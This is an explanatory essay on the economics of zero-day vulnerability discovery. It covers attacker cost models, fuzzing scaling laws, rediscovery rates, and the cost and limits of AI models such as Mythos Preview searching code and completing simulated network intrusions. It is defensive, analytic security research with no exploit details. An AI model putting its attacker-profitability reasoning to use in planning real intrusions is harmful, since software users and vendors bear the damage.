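# The economics of finding zero-day vulnerabilities: how compute and time costs shape attack and defence

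## What does an attacker pay for, and when is an attack worth the cost?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking over a machine remotely. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and the maker has had zero days to fix it. An N-day is a vulnerability that has been published or patched but remains on systems whose owners have not updated. Attackers need zero-days mostly against targets that patch promptly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, notes that organisations slow to patch are open to N-days anyway, which somebody else has already found.

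To get in through a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to achieve the attacker's aim. When no single exploit gets past all the defences, the attacker has to combine several into an exploit chain. For example, an office building might have a side door that opens if you lift the handle while pushing. The faulty latch is the vulnerability. It is a zero-day until the lock company learns of it. Once the company offers a new latch, the flaw is an N-day on every door that still has the old one. The exploit is a practised routine that opens the door silently every time. If the door leads only to a locked stairwell, the burglar needs another exploit to get through, and the two together make a chain.

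For decades, the people who searched for vulnerabilities were salaried specialists. AI models now do much of that work, and developers bill for what a model reads and writes by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate the cost of a search as the number of runs times the average token cost of a run, plus the cost of the machines and storage around the model. A run is one attempt to find or exploit a flaw by an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps. They quote $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. At those prices, a hypothetical run that reads two million tokens and writes a hundred thousand costs $12.50, and a thousand such runs cost $12,500, excluding machines and storage.

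Many runs find nothing, so the cost of one successful run understates the cost of finding a flaw. The Internet Governance Project relays figures from a 2026 search in which the run that found a critical flaw cost under $50, while all of the roughly one thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. A better measure than either number is the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeeded.

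### The stages of an attack

Before AI, the search for vulnerabilities took mainly expert time. Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the trade how long it took. One company said two or three weeks, and another said about a month on average and very rarely more than two months. Much of that time was preparation. Setting up a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, could take longer than anything that followed, though once running the fuzzer might find shallow flaws in seconds. Reading code by hand took days to months and found deeper flaws. Computation can now replace much of this work, and it substitutes for expert time most directly in the search.

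Next, somebody has to confirm the find. A search produces candidate reports, any of which may be a false alarm, and checking one has traditionally taken a person with the skill to reproduce the fault. Pesoli and colleagues count this work as part of producing the finding, which seems right, since an unconfirmed report is of little use to anyone. An attacker can save effort here in a way a defender cannot, because a working exploit confirms the fault it uses, and an attacker who has one can discard the other candidates.

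Writing the exploit took a median of 22 days in the RAND data, with a range from one day to 955. These are calendar days, which overstate the labour in the slow cases. Some exploits were set aside until a customer wanted them or a colleague had a new idea. Others took longer because they were unreliable (one worked in the laboratory but failed outside it), because they needed several flaws, or because the buyer wanted them to work on many versions of the product. The attacker also needs a test laboratory with copies of the target, and has to revisit the exploit whenever the maker changes the code around the flaw.

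The attacker's next expense is staying undetected during the intrusion. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), a study of how organisations decide what to patch first, adds a surcharge to the cost of the exploit for the risk of detection, which grows with the importance of the system under attack, and a second surcharge that depends on how far the attack has progressed. These surcharges are modelling conventions that nobody has measured, but leaving out the risk of detection makes the attacker's position look better than it is. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) makes this point about a British government test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, in which the networks were poorly defended and the model was not penalised for conspicuous activity. Moving cautiously takes time, and more computation does not obviously shorten it. An attacker who is detected can also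 lose the exploit, because a defender who captures it can pass it to the vendor for patching.

An attacker who wants money must finally turn access into money. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain its popularity partly by the low cost of this last stage, which is low because a ready market supplies the tools and the same demand works on almost anybody. Reading through a victim's files to find the one document worth a large payment used to take too much human effort to do at scale. Language models can do this reading, so it too becomes a matter of computation. Other attackers want trade secrets, disruption or an adversary's military plans instead of money. For them the last stage is analysis, and the gain is much harder to estimate in money.

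### The break-even condition

An attack pays when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the total cost, including the risk of being caught. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, write a bare version of this for an attacker facing a defended target. If the attack costs c, a success brings in b, and the defence works with probability d, then attacking is worthwhile only when

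b × (1 − d) > c.

The defence makes attacks unprofitable when d, the share of attempts it stops, exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of an attempt and b is the prize. If an attack costs a tenth of the prize, the defence has to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts. If the cost falls to a hundredth of the prize, it has to stop more than 99 per cent, even though the target and the prize are the same.

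The bare version lacks a penalty for the attacker who gets caught. It also treats each attack as a separate purchase, whereas one exploit can serve against many victims. Carlini and colleagues handle the sharing with a formula of their own, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. Putting the pieces together gives

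N × (p × G − c − r) > F.

F is the one-off cost of searching for a vulnerability, confirming it and writing the exploit, and N is the number of targets. For each target, p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success, c is the cost of making the attempt and collecting the money, and r is the expected cost of being caught.

Suppose a gang is considering an attack on the customers of an accounting program. All the numbers here are invented. Finding a flaw costs $20,000, confirming it $5,000 and writing the exploit $25,000, so F is $50,000. The gang expects to succeed at one target in ten and collect $40,000 each time, an average of $4,000 per attempt. Each attempt costs $1,000 and carries a 1 per cent chance of an arrest, which the gang would count as a $200,000 loss, so the risk adds an average of $2,000 to the cost. An average attempt therefore clears $1,000, and the gang needs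 fifty targets to recover F.

If a model does the search for $1,000 instead of $20,000, the outlay falls to $31,000 and the gang breaks even at thirty-one targets. The saving is significant, but much smaller than the twentyfold fall in search costs might suggest, because the search was only two fifths of the original outlay. By contrast, if the search still costs $20,000 but the customers' defences improve so that one attempt in twenty succeeds, an average attempt brings in $2,000 and costs $3,000. The gang then loses money however many targets it attacks, even if the exploit is free.

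Once the gang has found the exploit, it has spent the $50,000 whether or not it attacks, so only the terms inside the brackets matter to its decision. A gang that would never have begun the search may still find it worthwhile to use a stolen exploit.

The condition compares averages, which suits an attacker who makes many attempts and can absorb the failures. A small gang that can't afford to lose $50,000 may turn down an attack that would be profitable on average, and an intelligence agency may knowingly carry out one that loses money. The condition also adds up time and money as if they were interchangeable, a simplification that Carlini and colleagues acknowledge making too. It works less well when a patch may arrive before the exploit is ready.

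### From work factor to incentives

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* borrowed the idea of a work factor from physical security, comparing the cost of defeating a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Its example of a four-letter password shows that the same protection can be strong or weak depending on how much time and effort each guess takes. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords, which is enough to protect against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can try them all in less than a second.

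Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the work factor principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Instead of trying every key, attackers often search for a mistake in the implementation, as they do when looking for zero-days, and in 1975 nobody could confidently estimate how long such a search would take. The work factor also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain, so a designer can use it to judge whether an attacker could afford an attack, but not whether the attack would be worth the cost.

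In 2001, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. People often date the field of security economics from that paper, according to his later history, *Security Economics*. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, so the banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from being used against Amazon or Microsoft.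 He summarised the problem in a later interview, *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

The 2001 paper also makes an argument about the search itself. Its example is a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and so finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, can test for ten million hours a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs a year and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but this looks like a slip, since the stated inputs yield 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent. The corrected figures strengthen the argument, because Brian almost certainly misses Paddy's bug despite testing ten thousand times as much. Brian would have to find every bug to be sure of stopping Paddy, who can use any one of them.

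Anderson suggested that the defender could do better if one repair removed a whole class of bugs, or if designers made the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. He also considered what would happen if only 1 per cent of the bugs mattered for security. He thought this changed little, because Paddy would need a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. The model depends heavily on the assumption that different testers find different bugs. If both sides ran the same tool over the same code, Brian's chances would be much better.

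Sistany connects the old idea to the present one through the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that most software never had much technical protection. In his view it was protected by a commercial kind of obscurity, because the few experts spent their hours where the rewards were high and most software was not worth their trouble. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, still uses something very like the work factor. Evaluators can approve a product with known, unfixed flaws if an attack would demand enough of the attacker, based on a score that includes the time and expertise the attack needs. Certificates are reviewed when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when an attacker's time becomes cheaper.

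### Cost, price and damage

The cost of finding a flaw, its sale price and the harm it does are different amounts, though news reports often conflate them. Ablon and Bogart made a rough estimate, before AI, of about $30,000 in labour to find and exploit a flaw. They assumed a salary of $150,000 plus 40 per cent for overheads, with a month for the search and 22 days for the exploit. Most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 at the time. Not all of the difference was profit, because the $30,000 excludes equipment and, more importantly, failed searches.

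Costs alone do not determine an exploit's price. A buyer pays for what the exploit can do, for exclusive access to it, and for getting it in time, and will pay less if a stolen password would work as well. Pesoli and colleagues add that a candidate report, a confirmed vulnerability and a working chain are different products with different buyers. So a flaw that a model found for a few hundred dollars can be the starting point of a chain that a broker buys for millions.

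Damage is different again, because it falls on people who took no part in the sale. Bashir and colleagues model it separately, and the defender's loss does not affect the attacker's decision. In the earlier example of the gang and the accounting program, at the original prices, the gang just breaks even at fifty targets, with five successful attacks. If each success also costs the victim $300,000 in lost work, the victims lose $1.5 million on top of the $200,000 they pay in ransom. The program's maker could perhaps have found the same flaw for the same $20,000, but it bears none of the loss unless customers leave or a court intervenes.

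## Does each further vulnerability cost more to find than the last?

The cost of finding a flaw depends on how much people have already searched the same code, though the break-even condition treats it as fixed. A discovery curve, which plots distinct vulnerabilities found against total search effort, usually rises steeply at first and then flattens.

The curve flattens because some flaws are much easier to hit than others. Suppose a program has one flaw that a random test triggers one time in a hundred, and another that a test triggers one time in a million. A few hundred tests will almost certainly find the first, while the second will probably take about a million. The searcher tends to find the easy flaw first without aiming for it, and all later effort goes into looking for the flaws that remain.

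Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the flattening with two parameters:

R = C / t^α

R is the number of new vulnerabilities found per week after t weeks of searching. C sets the initial rate, and α sets how quickly the rate falls. The rate in week ten is a tenth of the rate in week one if α is 1, and about 40 per cent of it if α is 0.4. C and α both depend on the software as well as the searcher. For example, a high C can mean either a skilled searcher or a program with many vulnerabilities.

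### Speed against creativity

Lohn and Jackson compare four searchers. The first is a simple fuzzer that varies its inputs at random. Such fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4 in published experiments. The second is the crowd in a bug bounty programme, in which a software maker pays outsiders to report flaws. As a group, they had an α of about 0.4. The other two are hypothetical AI systems. One has the crowd's α but works ten times faster. The other starts at the crowd's rate but has an α ten times smaller, which Lohn and Jackson interpret as greater creativity.

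The totals below come from their formula and exclude the first week. The fuzzer's C comes from an 18-day test of the video software FFmpeg and fits an α of 3. The faster AI's C is based on the assumption that the AI makes ten times as many attempts a week as the bounty hunters.

| Searcher | C | α | Found after one year | Found after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
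| Bounty hunters | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| Faster AI | 24 | 0.4 | about 390 | about 1,660 |
| More creative AI | 6 | 0.04 | about 270 | about 2,520 |

The fuzzer initially finds vulnerabilities fourteen times as fast as the bounty hunters, but they overtake it after about sixteen weeks. When α is above 1, weekly finds shrink so quickly that their sum approaches a ceiling, here about 43, while for α below 1 there is no ceiling. For the same reason, the creative AI eventually overtakes the faster one, finding more per week within the first year and more in total after just under three years.

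The formula also gives the cost of the next find, which is t^α / C weeks of searching if every week costs the same. For the bounty hunters that is a little over a day at the start, nearly six days after a year and two weeks after ten years. For the fuzzer it is two hours at the start, almost twelve weeks by week ten and more than thirty years after a year. For the creative AI the cost rises by only 28 per cent in ten years. Each further vulnerability costs more than the last in all of these cases, but the increase is large enough to end the search for only some searchers.

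These numbers are only illustrative, because the fuzzer and the bounty hunters searched different software, the fuzzer's count includes bugs that may not matter for security, and nobody measured the 0.04. Lohn and Jackson say the mathematics is too uncertain for precise projections.

They conclude that a developer who wants to clear out flaws before release should prefer speed to creativity, because a creative searcher would keep finding flaws for years, giving attackers more to exploit and defenders more to manage. This seems right if the release date is close. But the faster AI in the table never runs out of flaws to find either, and a fuzzer that stops finding flaws has only run out of the ones it can find, so a more creative attacker can still find the others.

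### Twice the machines, hardly any more flaws

Searchers can also buy more computers instead of waiting. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied the effect of adding machines, using two popular fuzzers, almost three hundred open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They simulated larger fleets by rescaling time, counting six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight.

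In experiments, doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same known vulnerabilities. On a set of test programs, 512 machines took less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional new vulnerability found within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so exponential growth in computing brought only linear growth in discoveries. A straight line fitted to the number of additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97 per cent of the variation.

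Their explanation starts from the chance pᵢ that a single test triggers flaw i. After n tests, the expected number of flaws found is the sum, over all the flaws, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Doubling the number of tests roughly doubles the chance of finding any one flaw, as long as that chance is small. But suppose each test has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the first flaw, one in 2,000 of finding the second, one in 4,000 of finding the third, and so on. Then each doubling of the tests finds about one more flaw, and the tenth flaw takes 512 times as many tests as the first. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand flaws with odds scattered over a range like this and got nearly the same straight line as in their experiments. The law would fail if all flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

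They give an example based on Google, which was running its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding anything new, rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker who wants five more in a month from the same fuzzer needs another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. If the five finds are spread evenly over that increase, each one multiplies the fleet by about 2.5. The first takes 6.3 million machines, the second 16 million, the third 40 million, the fourth 100 million and the fifth all 250 million. An attacker with only twice Google's machines can expect about three quarters of a flaw. (Böhme and Falk put the chance of a find at about 15 per cent or less, but they appear to have spread one flaw over the hundredfold increase instead of five.)

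A defender who has run a tool at scale has made that tool very expensive for an attacker to use. The real cost is probably even higher, because the model assumes that all machines share their discoveries instantly. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share discoveries did not do much better than 32 cruder ones that do not learn from their own results.

The law assumes that the tool stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the result, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed, and that a fuzzer that understands the format of its input can reach more code with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that searchers who have stopped finding flaws need better fuzzers more than more machines. The line can bend even when the tool doesn't change. When Böhme and Falk ran one fuzzer for three months on libxml2,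 a library that reads XML files, the finds sped up partway through and then followed a second straight line.

In Lohn and Jackson's formula, Böhme and Falk's law corresponds to an α of 1, the border between searchers that hit a ceiling and searchers that don't. The bounty hunters are on the side without a ceiling. They need about 3.2 times the effort to double their total finds, so the effort grows faster than the finds, but not exponentially. Where AI models fall on this scale matters a great deal for defence. A model that reads code may find in a few hundred attempts a vulnerability that random input would hit once in a billion. In that case, a fuzzer's long run without a find is weak evidence of what the model will find. But a single model can also saturate, when its further runs mostly repeat earlier finds.

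### Does the stock run out?

For about twenty years, security specialists have disagreed about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find if flaws are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense, because so many others remain. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes the security writer Dan Geer's belief that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for somebody to corner the world market in them. Spring thinks the supply is practically unlimited.

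*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) summarises two early studies that looked for signs of depletion in the historical record. Rescorla (2004) modelled discoveries as arriving at a roughly constant rate and concluded that finding and fixing flaws might not improve security much. Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied 7.5 years and 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security. Reports of flaws in its original code fell by a statistically significant amount, but the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

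The two results do not necessarily conflict. The number of vulnerabilities found each year could stay steady because the supply is inexhaustible, because more people are searching harder for a shrinking supply, or because programmers keep adding new flaws. Ozment and Schechter ruled out the last explanation by looking at OpenBSD's old code separately, and found that discoveries in it declined. Their result is the better evidence on whether a fixed body of code gets harder to search, although OpenBSD is not typical software.

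Most code keeps changing, though. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, falling by a factor of ten to a hundred after thorough review. At those rates, an update with 100,000 new lines would contain 300 to 2,000 bugs, of which 3 to 200 would remain after thorough review. Only some of them are vulnerabilities, but nobody has searched for them before, so the easy ones are still there and discoveries come quickly again at first.

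Changes to existing code can remove flaws as well as create them. Of the 207 exploits in the RAND data, 21 stopped working on current versions because the maker had rewritten the code, apparently without noticing the flaw. A rewrite can also make an existing flaw usable for the first time. One vulnerability was useless on the 32-bit version of a system but exploitable on the 64-bit version, where it lasted more than five years before a patch. RAND researchers found that the average interval between minor updates ranged from 20 days for mobile phones to 178 days for industrial control systems. They also estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost one programme $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because it was uncertain how long the underlying vulnerabilities would last.

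Spring's argument is theoretical. Listing all of a program's vulnerable states requires knowing which states it can reach, and hence whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide this for every program. Real computers, unlike Turing's imaginary machine, have finite memory, but Spring answers that a program connected to a network can keep reading and writing indefinitely. Even without a network connection, a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, far more than the 10^77 possibilities that cryptographers consider safely beyond any exhaustive search.

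This argument makes a strong case that nobody can certify an ordinary program as free of flaws by checking everything. It is weaker evidence that the flaws exist, because a set too large to search may still contain very few. It also sets no limit on how much the next flaw might cost to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders could make finding a flaw cost more than the flaw is worth. That question matters more to an attacker deciding whether to start searching than whether the supply of flaws is infinite.

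Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos offer a proof by construction that an infinite set of vulnerabilities exists. They wrote a 622-line program that contains eleven vulnerabilities and, each time it runs, writes a new module with five more. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, so the number has no upper bound. Each module can be repaired separately, so they argue that each flaw would get its own entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One objection is that we can learn little about the flaws programmers make by accident from a program built to produce them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set exists, not where the flaws come from.

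That reply is fair, but it limits what the proof can settle. They say the proof does not show that any particular program has endless flaws, and that people may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a well-engineered one. They also distinguish vulnerabilities from exploits. By the end of 2025, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited listed 1,484 of the more than 200,000 published.

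A direct count of vulnerabilities would help more than either theory. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring explains that this works badly for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and because the method requires independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't produce. Overlap between searchers therefore can't give a reliable total, but it still shows how often one side's work affects the other's.

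### When two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart measured the share of a private stock of exploits that became public through somebody else's discovery. The median share was 0.87 per cent over a 90-day interval and 5.76 per cent over a year. Across all 14 years of data, the share reached 40 per cent.

Ablon and Bogart estimated from a sample of 127 exploits that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after the initial discovery. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average relies on extrapolation. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. By comparison, only a tenth of the exploits took more than 90 days to write. Neither the type of vulnerability nor the platform clearly predicted how long an exploit would last,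 though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

The rediscovery rates have a sampling problem too. A commentator noted in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the sample is small and may be unrepresentative, and that the data record when flaws became public. If an intelligence agency finds a rival's zero-day and keeps it secret, these figures don't count the rediscovery.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses far more data, with 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. It counts a rediscovery when a different person reported a flaw already in the tracker.

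| Flaws affecting | Chromium: rediscovered | Firefox: rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Released versions | 8.63% | 9.27% |
| Development versions only | 4.26% | 12.37% |

Flaws in released versions of Chromium appear harder to find than those in development versions, even though they were rediscovered at twice the rate. The released versions had 1,297 outside reporters against 198 for the development versions, and their flaws stayed unpatched for 81 days on average instead of 12, so equally easy flaws would probably have been rediscovered far more than twice as often. Atefi and colleagues conclude that testing during development removes many of the easy flaws. They also note that rediscoveries cluster in the first days after a report and then tail off slowly, which they take as a sign that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and many others can stay hidden for years.

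The browser rates are about ten times RAND's 90-day rate, although the average browser flaw in a released version was open to rediscovery for slightly less than 90 days. This is probably partly because many bounty hunters search the same two products. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from those public researchers report, and use different techniques to find them. Even the browser rates may be too low, since programmes rarely pay for duplicates and hunters have little reason to report a flaw they know has already been reported.

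When overlap is low, a defender who finds more flaws removes few of the ones an attacker holds. Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and the attacker holds ten of them. A defender who finds and fixes 100 will on average remove half of one of those ten, and would have to fix 1,000 to remove five. Anderson's Brian faces the same problem with Paddy, and the RAND data suggest that it occurs in practice. An attacker who loses about 6 per cent of their exploits a year needs only a few spares to keep operating.

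The problem is worse because people look in different places. Atefi and colleagues found that Google's and Mozilla's own teams reported significantly different kinds of flaws from outside hunters. The few flaws that attackers were known to have used also differed, at least in severity and in the versions they affected. In Firefox, outside hunters rarely reported flaws in the component where attackers had exploited the most.

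But a defender's work has an effect that the overlap figures don't reflect. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and fixing the easy ones makes the attacker's replacements take longer to find, even though it barely reduces the existing stock. On the bounty hunters' curve, an attacker who searches as they do but starts after they have worked for a year needs nearly six days to find a first flaw, instead of about one. Some people have argued against looking for flaws proactively because patches draw attackers' attention to them. Atefi and colleagues answer that this would make sense only if rediscovery were negligible, and by their figures it isn't.

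None of these rates measures overlap between AI searchers. The RAND data end in 2016 and the browser data in 2022, and both mostly reflect the work of people and older tools. If attackers and defenders now rent the same few models, they may find many of the same flaws, and a defender who searches first could remove much more of what an attacker would find. Overlap may stay as low as before if models differ as much as people do, or if their instructions lead them to different parts of the code. To test this directly, researchers could have different models search the same code separately, decide which reports describe the same flaw, and count the flaws that more than one model found.

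## Is the search a lottery that the larger budget wins?

The search mentioned earlier, whose thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total, was Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In each run, a fresh copy of the model received the source code, a working copy of the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. It read code, tested possible flaws and finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

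An average run therefore cost about $20. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, the average finding cost between $330 and $560. These figures are for candidate reports and exclude the checking that Pesoli and colleagues count as part of the cost. Someone who wanted only the most serious flaw would have paid the full $20,000 for it.

Carlini and colleagues say that the price of the successful run, less than $50, "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Quoting it as the cost of finding the flaw is like quoting the price of the winning ticket as the cost of winning a lottery. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

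### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose every run costs $20 and has the same one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, whatever happened in the other runs. A searcher who continues until the first success then pays $20,000 on average. The chance of at least one success in n runs follows Böhme and Falk's expression for fuzzers,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is now the chance per run.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
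|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 693 | $13,860 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |
| 4,600 | $92,000 | 99% |

More than a third of searchers who spend the average amount find nothing. On these assumptions, the money they have spent doesn't bring them any closer to a success, which will still cost another $20,000 on average. Anyone who wants to be 95 per cent sure of success needs a budget of about three times the average cost, which a small gang may not have.

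A single campaign gives only a rough estimate of the chance that a run will succeed. With one success in 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from one in 180 down to one in 39,500. At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding the flaw could be anything from $3,600 to nearly $800,000. Anthropic also chose which searches to write about, and it had less reason to publicise one that found nothing serious.

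The runs also differed in their odds of success, because Anthropic's team pointed each one at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. If only one file could reveal the OpenBSD flaw, runs on other files had practically no chance of finding it, and the number of passes needed depends on how often a run on the right file succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, a searcher needs five complete passes, costing $100,000, to be more than 95 per cent sure of finding the flaw. If it nearly always succeeds, one pass is enough and paying for a second adds little. The published totals fit both possibilities.

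Running many copies at once shortens the search far more than it raises the cost. Suppose a run takes two hours (an invented figure) and the chance of success is again one in 1,000. Making one run at a time takes 2,000 hours on average, or 83 days. With batches of 100 runs, the average wait falls to 21 hours and the average cost rises by only $1,000, to $21,000, because some runs in the last batch turn out to be unnecessary. Starting 3,000 runs together gives a 95 per cent chance of success within two hours, but commits the searcher to $60,000. A team of people can't compress a month of reading code in this way, but a searcher using a model can at first gain a lot of speed for very little extra money, provided the model's supplier allows that many simultaneous runs.

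### Security as proof of work

In the week after Anthropic's announcement, Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argued from numbers like these that security was coming to resemble proof of work, the contest that some cryptocurrencies rely on. In proof of work, computers guess at a puzzle that has no shortcut, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often. "You don't get points for being clever," Breunig wrote. "You win by paying more." He argued that to harden a system, its defenders must spend more tokens on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

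He expected widely used open-source software to benefit, because the many companies that depend on it can all pay to search it, although such software is also a more valuable target. He also expected developers, after writing and reviewing their code, to add a hardening stage in which models search for exploits until the budget runs out. That budget would depend on what an exploit is worth to an attacker.

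Breunig's evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Models were still making progress at the largest budgets, and AISI expected them to improve further with more tokens.

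Breunig put the cost at $12,500 per attempt and $125,000 for all ten, which works out to almost $42,000 per success. This is probably far too high. The estimate assumes $125 per million tokens, five times what Anthropic charges for text written by Opus 4.6, and agents spend most of their tokens on reading, which costs less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much for the same mix of tokens, an attempt would cost about $425 and a completed attack about $1,400.

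More fundamentally, the test measured intrusion into a network, not the discovery of unknown flaws in well-tested software. AISI built vulnerabilities into the network, arranged them in a sequence, and gave the model initial access, so there was always a route to the end. Someone looking for a zero-day in OpenBSD has no guarantee that there is one to find. The network was also poorly defended, as Sistany noted.

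Even if discovery does work like a lottery, spending more than the attacker may not be enough, as in Anderson's example of Brian, the defender, and Paddy, the attacker. Suppose a program has twenty serious flaws, and each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any given flaw. The defender spends $60,000 on 3,000 runs and fixes every flaw they find, which leaves one on average. An attacker who then spends $20,000 still has a 47 per cent chance of finding a flaw. To cut that chance below 5 per cent, the defender would have to spend about $110,000, or five and a half times as much as the attacker.

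### When more runs stop helping

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses are certain to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, so the side with more computing power eventually wins, but no number of model runs is certain to find a bug. Different runs can follow different lines of reasoning about a piece of code, but both the code and the model limit how many there are. After enough runs, he argued, the results depend on the model's intelligence rather than the number of runs. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, would matter more than additional processors.

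Part of his argument concerns saturation, where repeated runs find fewer and fewer new flaws. Suppose a model can find 40 flaws in a program, each with a 5 per cent chance per run, and a run costs $20. The first run finds two flaws on average, at $10 each. After twenty runs, the model has found about 26 of the 40, and the next new one costs about $28. After a hundred runs, it has found nearly all of them, and a new one costs about $1,700. Each run still reports two flaws on average, so a searcher who doesn't remove duplicates will keep thinking that flaws cost $10 each.

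Repetition appears to be a real problem. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues assigned different files to different runs, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. This delays the problem, but it will return once the model has looked carefully at every file.

A target can also have few findable flaws left because earlier searchers have removed them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly tried several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced issues than earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-examined one, but in this case a better model with a fresh budget added very little.

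The other part of antirez's argument is stronger. He thinks a weaker model could run forever and never find some flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, which depends on several oddities that look harmless separately. He tried GPT-OSS-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. In his account, weak models flag suspicious-looking code without identifying why the pieces matter together. Somewhat stronger models are less prone to report false problems but still can't find the real one, so they are less likely to report anything. If he is right, the number of reports is a poor guide to how close a model is to finding the flaw.

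A small change to the lottery formula allows for this possibility. If s is the probability that the model is capable of finding the flaw at all, the chance of success within n runs is

s × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

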